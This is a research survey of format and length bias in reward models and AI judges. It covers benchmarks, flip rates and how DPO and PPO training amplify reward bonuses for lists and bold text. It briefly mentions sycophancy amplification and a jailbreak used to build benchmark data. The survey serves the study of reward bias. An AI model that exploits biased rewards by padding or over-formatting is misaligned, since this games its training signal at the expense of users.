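The researchers started with 500 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. They excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one, with instructions to preserve everything else as far as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 304 in which it agreed with the original human choice.

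Their main measure counts only the pairs that a judge got right before the rewriting:

flip rate = correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting / all choices that were correct before it

This avoids counting mistakes as format bias when a judge cannot identify the better answer and would make them with or without formatting. The table shows nine of the 18 judges and reward models in the study. The length test works the same way but adds length instead of formatting.

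| Judge or reward model | Correct before formatting changed | Flip rate, formatting | Flip rate, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (AI judge) | 86.2% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini (AI judge) | 86.5% | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (AI judge) | 85.9% | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (AI judge) | 87.8% | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (AI judge) | 62.8% | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| Skywork-Reward V2, Llama version | 82.2% | 20.4% | 15.5% |
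| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 82.2% | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama version | 80.9% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.3% | 50.2% | 21.4% |

Formatting reversed more correct choices than length did for six of the seven reward models in the study. Among the AI judges, formatting had twice the effect of length on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but length had the larger effect on o4-mini. A judge's resistance to padding therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to formatting.

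Skywork-Reward v0.2 was also one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Those models chose structured answers about as often as people did when the content was the same, yet formatting reversed almost half of Skywork-Reward v0.2's correct choices when the content differed. These results are compatible because people may nearly always prefer the structured version of an answer, but only slightly, and choose the other answer whenever it is more accurate. A reward model can make the same choices as people when the content is the same and still give formatting far too much weight relative to content.

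Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a verdict helps AI judges resist bias, but the formatting results support this only weakly. Kimi K2 had the lowest flip rate, although it is not among the models they credit with advanced reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is among those models, but it did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-8B at 22.4%. They also credit larger and cleaner training data for the improvement from Skywork-Reward v0.2 to V2. That fits the fall from 46.8% to 20.4%, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

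The flip rate can exaggerate the harm, because some judgements are close calls that could go either way. Across all 12 biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices became wrong after the edits, but 291 of its wrong choices became correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of systematic bias. For the Llama version of Skywork-Reward V2 they were 288 and 243, a difference that could just about be chance, and the model's average score advantage for the better answer fell only from 9.15 to 8.54. These totals include biases unrelated to formatting, such as those for citations or a confident tone, so the balance for formatting alone may differ.

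The rewriting may have changed more than the layout. The length limit applied to the original pairs, and adding headings and labels can make an answer longer. In the paper's illustration of beauty bias, the attractive answer gains a bold title and the phrase "After careful calculation", which adds words and a claim of diligence. The final check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in contrast, probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. If formatting misled Gemini too, the check removed the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive.

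Human preferences are also a debatable standard of correctness, since the people who labelled the original pairs may themselves have been rewarding layout. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids this problem by using 500 maths problems. For each problem, the wrong solution has typeset equations, step headings and labels, the correct one is plain text, and the order of the two is random. Preferring the formatted solution is therefore an error rather than a matter of taste. However, the language model that prepared the solutions was meant to enhance the wrong ones and degrade the correct ones, so some correct solutions may have lost clarity along with their formatting.

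JudgeBiasBench also shows that ordinary accuracy tests can miss format bias. On the original pairs, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward V2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 both chose the better answer 82.2% of the time. Changing the formatting reversed 20.4% of the first model's correct choices and 35.2% of the second's.

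## Reward-model benchmarks that separate correctness from formatting

Accuracy tests are especially likely to miss format bias if the better answer is usually the more heavily formatted one. Suppose that in a benchmark of 100 pairs, the correct answer has more Markdown in 70 pairs, less in 10 and the same amount in 20. A reward model that always prefers the answer with more Markdown gets the 70 right, the 10 wrong and about half of the remaining 20 right by chance, so it scores about 80% without using the content.

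RewardBench mostly avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs in which only one of the two answers had bold text or a list.

| RewardBench category | Bold only in better answer | Bold only in worse answer | List only in better answer | List only in worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.44% | 0.00% | 3.69% | 0.64% |
| Chat Hard | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.89% | 2.67% |
| Safety | 0.47% | 0.04% | 3.68% | 8.36% |
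| Reasoning | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.16% | 0.31% |

They conclude that the imbalance is minimal. In the safety category, a preference for lists would lower a model's score, probably because harmful instructions often come as numbered steps while a refusal takes a sentence or two. The count leaves out headings and differences in the amount of formatting.

But a benchmark with so few contrasts in layout cannot detect format bias either. A reward model that always preferred the answer with a list would get at most 0.64% of the chat pairs wrong because of that preference. Detecting the bias requires many pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive layout.

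### How RM-Bench works

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such pairs in *RM-Bench*, starting with one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions from AlpacaEval, and the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that overcomes a model's usual refusals, to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For code and maths, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For safety, the correct response is to refuse harmful requests and to give helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

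GPT-4o's answers were already detailed and formatted in Markdown. The researchers had it remove the Markdown without altering the content, which gave a detailed plain-text version, and then summarise that version into a short one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three incorrect answers, which make nine comparisons. The benchmark groups them into three averages:

- **Easy** covers the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate form.
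- **Normal** covers the three in which both answers have the same form.
- **Hard** covers the three in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate form.

A hypothetical reward model gives every answer with Markdown the same high score and every other answer the same low score, and breaks ties at random. The grid shows how often it would choose the correct answer.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed, plain | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
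|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Correct: detailed, plain** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Its Easy score is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, (50 + 100 + 100) / 3, or 83.3%. Its Normal score is 50%, and its Hard score is (50 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 16.7%. The overall average is 50%, so the preference for Markdown does not raise it above chance. If the model also preferred longer answers among those without Markdown, it would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

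Real reward models also respond to content. If correctness adds c to an answer's reward and the more elaborate form adds f, the model is right on an Easy comparison when c + f is positive, on a Normal one when c is positive, and on a Hard one only when c is greater than f. In one of the paper's examples, about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to the correct answer, which described quantum superposition, and 0.01 less to an otherwise identical answer that described entanglement instead. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward by 0.19, from 4.47 to 4.66.

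A low Hard score can therefore mean that a model gives form too much weight or that it barely detects errors. The Normal score helps distinguish these cases because it depends only on c.

RM-Bench's more elaborate form also combines formatting with length, so the benchmark measures a joint preference for the two, not format bias alone. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the short version, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 in detailed Markdown. Safety answers average 172 tokens in detailed plain text and 385 in Markdown, a far larger increase than the markup itself should add. Only the code answers have similar lengths in both detailed versions, at 664 and 628 tokens.

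### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 20 models with the highest overall scores, 13 scored below 50% on Hard. The top model scored only 28.4% on the Hard comparisons for maths and 30.7% on those for code, where the errors were also difficult to recognise.

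Scores have since risen sharply. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on a much larger and more carefully checked collection of preference pairs, and the best reached 93.5% on Hard. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) still described the series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. The table compares it with older models and with the uncorrected reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for their experiments.

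| Reward model | Published score from | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX | 2024 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| OffsetBias | 2024 | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
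| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The best Skywork model loses only about four points between Easy and Hard, whereas its 2024 predecessor lost 42. Normal scores also rose, so part of the improvement comes from recognising errors better. The Gemma model, trained on an older and smaller Skywork data set, still scored below 50% in 2026, so newer reward models are not automatically more robust. A high Hard score also does not rule out format bias on other tests, as the JudgeBiasBench result for a Llama version of Skywork-Reward V2 shows.

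SOLAR had the best Hard score among the 20 leading models of 2024, but it was still biased. It did worse when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, which suggests a preference for short or plain answers. An unbiased model would score similarly on all three splits.

A higher score on Hard does not necessarily mean less format bias, because the test mixes length and formatting. OffsetBias beat its parent model, FsfairX, by seven points on Hard despite a stronger preference for lists. Its extra training targeted length bias, so the gain may come mostly from handling length better.

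### Real votes for the shorter answer

GPT-4o wrote the different versions of RM-Bench's answers to specification, so they may not resemble the choices users face. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, instead built Arena-StyleConflict from real votes. They took a public collection of Arena votes and kept English, single-turn conversations that did not involve code and had a clear winner. From these they selected pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the voter preferred the shorter answer. The test has 1,000 pairs, with every answer in its original wording and layout.

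The table gives their results for five reward models before any correction. Its overall RM-Bench scores weight every comparison equally, whereas the official method averages the four subject areas, so they are not directly comparable with the scores above.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard, overall | Hard, chat only | Hard, safety only | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 31.5% | 83.9% | 22.9% |
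| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 19.1% | 76.7% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 30.5% | 89.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 32.6% | 93.7% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 16.5% | 79.1% | 20.3% |

Overall Hard scores hide large differences between subjects. All five models did well on safety, where a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer, but each chose the correct chat answer less than a third of the time. The chat score is more informative than the overall score for developers concerned with ordinary conversation.

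The two tests also rank the models differently. The small Skywork model came first on RM-Bench Hard and second to last on Arena-StyleConflict. One reason may be that the right answer in RM-Bench doesn't depend on anyone's taste, while in Arena-StyleConflict it is whichever reply one voter preferred. That voter may have missed an error or liked a shorter reply.

Selecting pairs by the result of the vote also makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose that for every pair, 60% of voters would prefer the longer answer. The test would include only the pairs judged by the other 40%, so a reward model that predicted the majority preference perfectly would get every pair wrong, while one that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. RM-Bench guards against this with its Easy split, but Arena-StyleConflict has no matching set in which the longer answer won, so it is more useful for comparing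 reward models than for measuring how biased any one of them is.

The Markdown rule is also loose. A pair qualifies if both answers have the same amount of Markdown, including none, so all pairs test length but some don't test formatting.

### Benchmarks without a format control

RewardBench 2 reports separate scores for factuality, precise instruction-following, maths, safety, focus and ties (questions with several acceptable answers). None of these categories isolates formatting, and models with similar totals can differ greatly in how they respond to it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2 and 42.1% on RM-Bench Hard, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 75.5% and 67.9%. The Gemma model also scored 94.3% on the original RewardBench.

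Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first uses 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models to measure how often a reward model agrees with the voter, without adjusting for format. Arena's voters tend to favour Markdown, so a reward model that also favours it can score higher.

The second part has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 answers from the same language model, and a program checks which are correct, so formatting cannot influence the labels. However, the researchers did not match the formatting of correct and incorrect answers, so one group could contain more Markdown. They included a baseline that always prefers the longer answer. It chose correctly in only 46% of pairs, and in 31% of the coding pairs, so favouring length would not help a reward model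 here. They tested no equivalent baseline for Markdown.

### Do the scores predict what training produces?

The most direct evidence on format comes from four reward models in *RM-Bench*, each trained on a different set of preference pairs and then used to train a policy with PPO. *RM-Bench* measured how much each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated benchmark, fell once the benchmark controlled for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for policies whose reward model had a higher Hard score on chat. This is the expected pattern, but four models are too few to establish it firmly.

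Across maths, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). The RM-Bench figure was calculated from Hard scores for maths and safety but Normal scores for code, a choice that may have improved the correlation.

Frick and colleagues ran a larger test with people. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained the copies with DPO, and entered them on Arena, where the copies and a few comparison models received 12,190 votes. A reward model's agreement with the votes in the benchmark predicted the Arena score of the copy trained with it better than its accuracy on the checkable answers did. The researchers then recalculated the scores with style control,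 Arena's method of adjusting for length and formatting. Agreement with votes became a slightly weaker predictor, while accuracy on the checkable answers predicted the scores as well as before.

The policies kept most of their advantage after style control. The best policy led the untrained Llama model by 38 points before style control and by 32 points after. Training with the reward models had evidently done more than make its answers longer and more heavily formatted, although each score had a margin of error of about ten points.

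Some of the same reward models appear in both studies, and a high Hard score did not guarantee a popular policy. Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 56.1% on Hard, but its policy scored 1172 on Arena, the lowest of the nine. InternLM2-7B scored 45.1% on Hard, and its policy scored 1204 on Arena. With style control, the gap between the two policies was still 31 points. A reward model can have little formatting bias and still be poor at identifying answers that people find useful, so the Hard score is better for predicting a policy's style than its overall quality.

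An experiment in *BiasReducer* supports that narrower use. The researchers edited RM-Mistral-7B to reduce several biases, which raised its overall Hard score from 44.6% to 55.4%. They then trained policies on the original and edited versions. A small Qwen model's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward and 285 after training on the edited one. For a small Llama model, the averages were 301, 318 and 291. For both models, an AI judge rated the answers from the edited reward at least about as good as those from the original. These measurements cover length and needless detail, but not whether the policies used fewer lists or less bold text.

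## How training amplifies a reward for lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues tracked a preference for lists and bold text from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They added the preference to the labels on purpose, so they knew how much they had introduced.

### A few hundred biased pairs

They started with UltraFeedback, which has several rated answers to each prompt, and formed 71,600 pairs of answers whose ratings differed by more than one point. They removed the pairs that contained the format under test, then added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version was always labelled as better. They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this mixture and tested it on matched pairs.

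The table shows how often the formatted version won. The two columns come from separate sets of reward models, one trained with extra bold pairs and the other with extra list pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Stated share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
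| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

For lists, the first 100 pairs had most of the effect, and the next 900 added only eight percentage points. For bold text, the large jump, to 88.0%, came between 250 and 500 pairs. Each rate was measured on 200 test pairs, so the earlier rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance, but the jump to 88.0% could not. Another reward model, trained with 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs, preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. The researchers used more list pairs because the bold preference tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

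Five hundred pairs among 71,600 can affect the reward model because nothing else in the data bears on format, even though a batch of 128 contains fewer than one of them on average. Suppose the reward is a score for content plus a bonus b for having a list. In a pair without lists, b does not appear, so tens of thousands of ordinary pairs leave it unchanged. In an added pair, the content is the same on both sides and cancels out, which reduces the loss to −log σ(b). This loss keeps falling as b rises, so b keeps growing until training ends.

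The best-fitting bonus would be smaller if the data also held 5,000 matched pairs in which the list won exactly half the time. Lists would then win 3,000 of the 5,500 pairs, and the bonus would be log(3,000/2,500), or 0.18, which gives the list a 55% chance of winning. The experiment is therefore a realistic warning about rare formats such as bold text, which appears in about 3% of UltraFeedback's answers, but it is less realistic for lists, which appear in about 30%.

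The stated shares may also be too low. If Zhang and colleagues counted the 71,600 pairs before removing the formatted ones, as the order of their description suggests, the 500 pairs could have made up as much as 1.6% of the remaining data. They also made the added pairs and the test pairs in the same way, so a reward model could have learned to recognise text that had lost its list markers rather than to prefer lists.

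However, ordinary data can produce just as strong a preference. When the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on unmodified UltraFeedback data, it preferred bold text in 89.0% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%.

### From a small bonus to a large share

A reward model's preference can grow again when a policy trains against it. The exact solution behind DPO, which weights each answer by exp(r/β) under a KL penalty of strength β, shows by how much. If every list earns a bonus b and the quality of answers is otherwise unrelated to format, the quality terms cancel, and what remains is a rule about odds:

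new odds of a list = old odds × exp(b/β)

If a list earns a bonus of 0.2, the penalty strength is 0.1 and the starting model uses a list in 30% of its answers, the starting odds of a list are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, which gives 3.17, or a share of 76%. If the developers then train again from the resulting model with the same settings, the second round multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the share to 96%.

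Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.2 gives an answer with a list only a 55% chance of beating an equally good answer without one. The labeller's odds of preferring the list are exp(0.2), or 1.22 to 1, but training with β at 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds of writing a list by exp(0.2/0.1), which is 1.22 raised to the tenth power, or about 7.4. With β at 1, the share of answers with lists would rise only from 30% to 34%.

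These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They rest on four assumptions: training finds the exact optimum, the bonus is the same everywhere, quality is independent of format, and the starting model has a 30% chance of using a list on every prompt. The last two are the least realistic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version that needs neither of them. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the result holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For one prompt, the change in the trait's share is

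p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all its answers. In the example above, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92, or 0.46, the same rise from 30% to 76%.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the starting model always or never uses a list for a given prompt. A model that answers every recipe request with a list and every other request in prose could use lists in 30% of its responses and still show no amplification. The simple odds rule therefore tends to overestimate the change when applied to an average across prompts.

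The averages m₁ and m₀ depend on everything the reward model responds to, not just layout. If answers with lists also tend to be more complete, lists will spread even when the bonus for the list itself is zero. An increase in lists during training therefore does not prove format bias. Whether lists spread can also depend on how strongly the policy is optimised. Under light optimisation, lists spread if their average reward is higher. Strong optimisation favours the few answers with the highest rewards, so lists can spread even if the typical list scores worse than the typical paragraph.

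The effect of the bonus depends on both its size and the strength of the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that number. Two reward models can therefore pick the same winner in every pair and still produce policies with very different amounts of formatting. For the same reason, the 77.5% win rate for lists is not enough to predict the share of responses that will contain lists.

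### What training did to two Llama models

Zhang and colleagues first used offline DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already produced a lot of Markdown. The policy generated five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair. The researchers did this with each of four reward models: one without added pairs, one biased towards bold, one towards lists and one towards both.

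All four policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. The plotted shares lie roughly between 40% and 65% for bold text and between 58% and 70% for lists, so the increase in lists was at most about 12 points.

The reward model without added pairs is the most informative case. It chose the list in only 51.0% of matched pairs, essentially no preference, yet the policy trained with it wrote more lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted answers from the training data is not enough to solve the problem. That is correct as practical advice, but the reward model may have scored the policy's answers with lists higher because they were longer or more thorough than its other answers, rather than because they contained lists.

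The second experiment began with a model that used less formatting, a version of Llama 3 8B trained only on example answers. It used bold text in 0.37% of its answers to AlpacaEval's prompts and lists in 27%. The reward model was the one biased towards both. Offline DPO used all 60,000 training prompts at once, while iterative DPO used 20,000 in each of three rounds, so both required the same number of reward model scores. Iterative DPO also reset the reference model to the current policy each round.

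The last column of the table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length. The bottom two rows show models that other teams trained from the same starting point, using their own reward models and no planted pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with a list | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
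| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO model | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

Iterative DPO added much more formatting than offline DPO did. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues infer that extra data matters little beyond some point, and that a policy exploits a biased reward more efficiently when it keeps producing new answers. Resetting the reference model may also contribute, because under the odds rule it moves the policy's optimum, whereas more prompts only bring the policy closer to the existing one. The experiment combined new answers with reference resets, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

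The measured effect compounds far less than the rule predicts. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of a list by 2.2. If each of three rounds had done the same, the final share of responses with lists would have been about 80%, but it was 55.6%. For bold text, the same calculation gives 86%, but the actual share was 26.9%. This is probably because the model rarely produced lists or bold text on many of the prompts, so training had little to amplify there.

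The researchers also report that PPO produces more bias than offline DPO. This is clearly true of bold text, but the two-point difference for lists could easily be due to chance with 805 prompts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the initial KL penalty was 0.01 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and a weaker penalty should by itself lead to more formatting.

The bottom two rows largely address an obvious weakness of the design, its use of planted labels. With ordinary preference data, the other teams' models had about as many lists as the deliberately biased ones, and RLHFlow's model had even more bold text. The large difference in bold text between the other teams' two models also suggests that the result depends heavily on the reward model and training set-up.

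Iterative DPO more than tripled the length-adjusted win rate. That rate is not adjusted for formatting, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's own preference for formatted answers. Changes were modest on tasks with checkable answers. The score on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO. Coding scores stayed within about one point of the starting model's.

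### Choosing the best of 256 answers

With best-of-n sampling, any increase in formatting must come from the reward model's scoring. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 256 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using AlpacaEval's prompts and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback.

| Reward model that chose the answer | AlpacaEval, bold | AlpacaEval, lists | UltraFeedback, bold | UltraFeedback, lists |
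|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 53.6% | 67.5% | 38.7% | 53.3% |
| Trained without added pairs | 60.5% | 69.9% | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| 500 bold pairs added | 65.8% | 72.8% | 45.5% | 57.2% |
| 1,000 list pairs added | 59.4% | 71.7% | 42.9% | 60.1% |
| Both added | 59.1% | 72.7% | 49.5% | 61.9% |

Every reward model, including the one trained without added pairs, selected formatted answers more often than the policy wrote them on average. On AlpacaEval's prompts, selecting with that model raised the share of bold answers by seven percentage points, and adding the 500 bold pairs raised it by another five. The model trained with both kinds of added pairs, though, chose bold answers on AlpacaEval no more often than the model trained with neither, but on UltraFeedback it chose them seven points more often.

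The increases are modest for a choice among 256 answers. If the model had a real chance of using bold on every prompt and the reward depended mainly on bold, nearly all of the selected answers would contain it. Either the prompt largely determines the layout of this model's answers, or the format bonus is small compared with the effect of other differences between the answers. Evidently, reward models that prefer the formatted answer in 80% or more of matched pairs can have a fairly mild effect when the candidates also differ in content.

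### Other open models

A comparison of two Gemma models fits the view that policies pick up the format biases of their reward model. One developer trained Gemma-2-9B-it further with SimPO, a method related to DPO, using ArmoRM to choose the preferred answers. In matched pairs, ArmoRM had favoured bold text but not lists. After this training, the share of AlpacaEval answers with bold text rose from 86.9% to 90.9%, while the share with lists fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. The fall in lists is small enough to be chance, but lists did not increase along with bold text.

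All of these policies have eight or nine billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run the experiments on models such as Llama 70B. They also counted only whether an answer contained any bold text or list, so a single bold word counts the same as a page of nested bullets. The figures do not measure whether the formatting helped anyone.

### Formatting in deployed models

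Some evidence for large commercial models comes from developers' repeated efforts to reduce formatting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that a March 2025 update to GPT-4o used "fewer markdown hierarchies and emojis". MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026 and promised the same information without unnecessary formatting. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI updated the model again to give fewer "bullet-heavy responses". In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced more focused answers from a newer model, and 9to5Mac quotes the company's promise of "tighter formatting".

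That makes four such announcements in 17 months, across three generations of models. Either the habit returned with new models or the earlier corrections were incomplete. The announcements describe the habit but do not measure it or identify its cause. A reward that favours bullets would explain them, as would example answers full of Markdown or users growing tired of a layout they once liked.

Anthropic has tried to control formatting through the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the company publishes the current and past prompts for its consumer apps. In an earlier post, Willison suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. On that reading, an instruction against bullet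 points is evidence of a trained habit, though it doesn't show how common the habit was.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared two of these prompts, using a copy of the newer one from GitHub. The Claude Fable 5 prompt called for prose without bullets in reports and explanations unless the user asked for a list or ranking. The Fable 5.1 prompt allowed lists wherever they help with clarity, but told the model to avoid formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, where it could seem too formal. Both prompts ruled out bullet points when declining a request.

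Breunig thinks the stricter rule made the writing worse because Fable 5 would "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. This is one reader's impression, and Breunig blames the prompt for only part of the problem. But if it is right, a ban on Markdown can remove the visible bullets without fixing the choppy, disconnected writing that made them a poor choice. That would look like an improvement when measured by counts of lists and bold text, like those in the Llama experiments.

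## Removing format bias from reward models

The simplest way to keep a reward model from learning a format bias is to delete every training pair in which either answer contains bold text or a list. When Zhang and colleagues did this to their UltraFeedback data, they lost 57% of the pairs, but the bias almost disappeared. In matched pairs, the new reward model chose the bold version 49.0% of the time and the list version 52.5%, compared with 89.0% and 92.5% for a model trained on all the data. But the new model was worse at judging content. Its accuracy on Chat Hard, RewardBench's set of difficult chat prompts, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%, and it lost between 3.7 and 7.6 points in the other three categories.

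These accuracies leave out RewardBench pairs in which only one answer has bold text or a list, so a preference for either format could not have inflated the original scores. Zhang and colleagues blame the smaller data set for the loss. But they did not train a comparison model on a random 43% of the pairs, so the choice of pairs may also have mattered. Answers with lists tend to be long and detailed, so a model trained without them has fewer comparisons of such answers to learn from.

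### A separate score for formatting

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a correction that keeps all the data. They adapted ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues (2024) designed for length bias. The reward model gets two outputs, or heads, instead of one: a quality score r_Q and a format score r_F. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the labels:

ranking loss = −log σ(r_Q(x, y_w) + r_F(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_F(x, y_l))

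The format score can thus absorb whatever part of the labels formatting explains. But nothing in this loss determines which head does which job, so training adds a second one:

correlation loss = |ρ(r_Q, n)| − ρ(r_F, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers, which runs from −1 to 1. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with the count and the format score is perfectly correlated with it. Training minimises the ranking loss plus λ times the correlation loss, computed separately for the preferred and the rejected answers. After training, developers discard the format score and use only the quality score, r_Q.

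According to the paper, the evaluation used the format head, but this appears to be a mistake. A score trained to rise with the number of list items would be higher for the list in nearly every matched pair, not in about half of them.

The correlation loss works well for length, because every answer has a length, but few of UltraFeedback's answers contain bold text. If no answer in a batch has any, n is zero throughout and the correlation is undefined. If exactly one answer has some, the formula reduces to

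ρ = (r_k − r̄) / (s · √(B − 1))

where r_k is that answer's score, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the batch, and B is the number of answers. Training then pulls the quality score of that one answer towards the average, whether the answer is excellent or wrong. A full batch of 128 preferred answers would usually contain some. But developers often split a batch across several processors, and if each one computes the correlation for 16 answers, most of these groups will contain no bold text.

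To fix this, Zhang and colleagues sort the pairs by whether they contain the format and skip the correlation loss for batches without it, a method they call reordering. The table shows the effect, with λ at 0.2 in the last row and 0.1 in the others.

| Training method | Bold version wins | List version wins | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
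| Deletion | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads, bold | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads, bold, reordered | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two heads, lists | – | 57.0% | 98.4% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| Two heads, lists, reordered | – | 54.0% | 98.4% | 72.9% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Two heads, both, reordered | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

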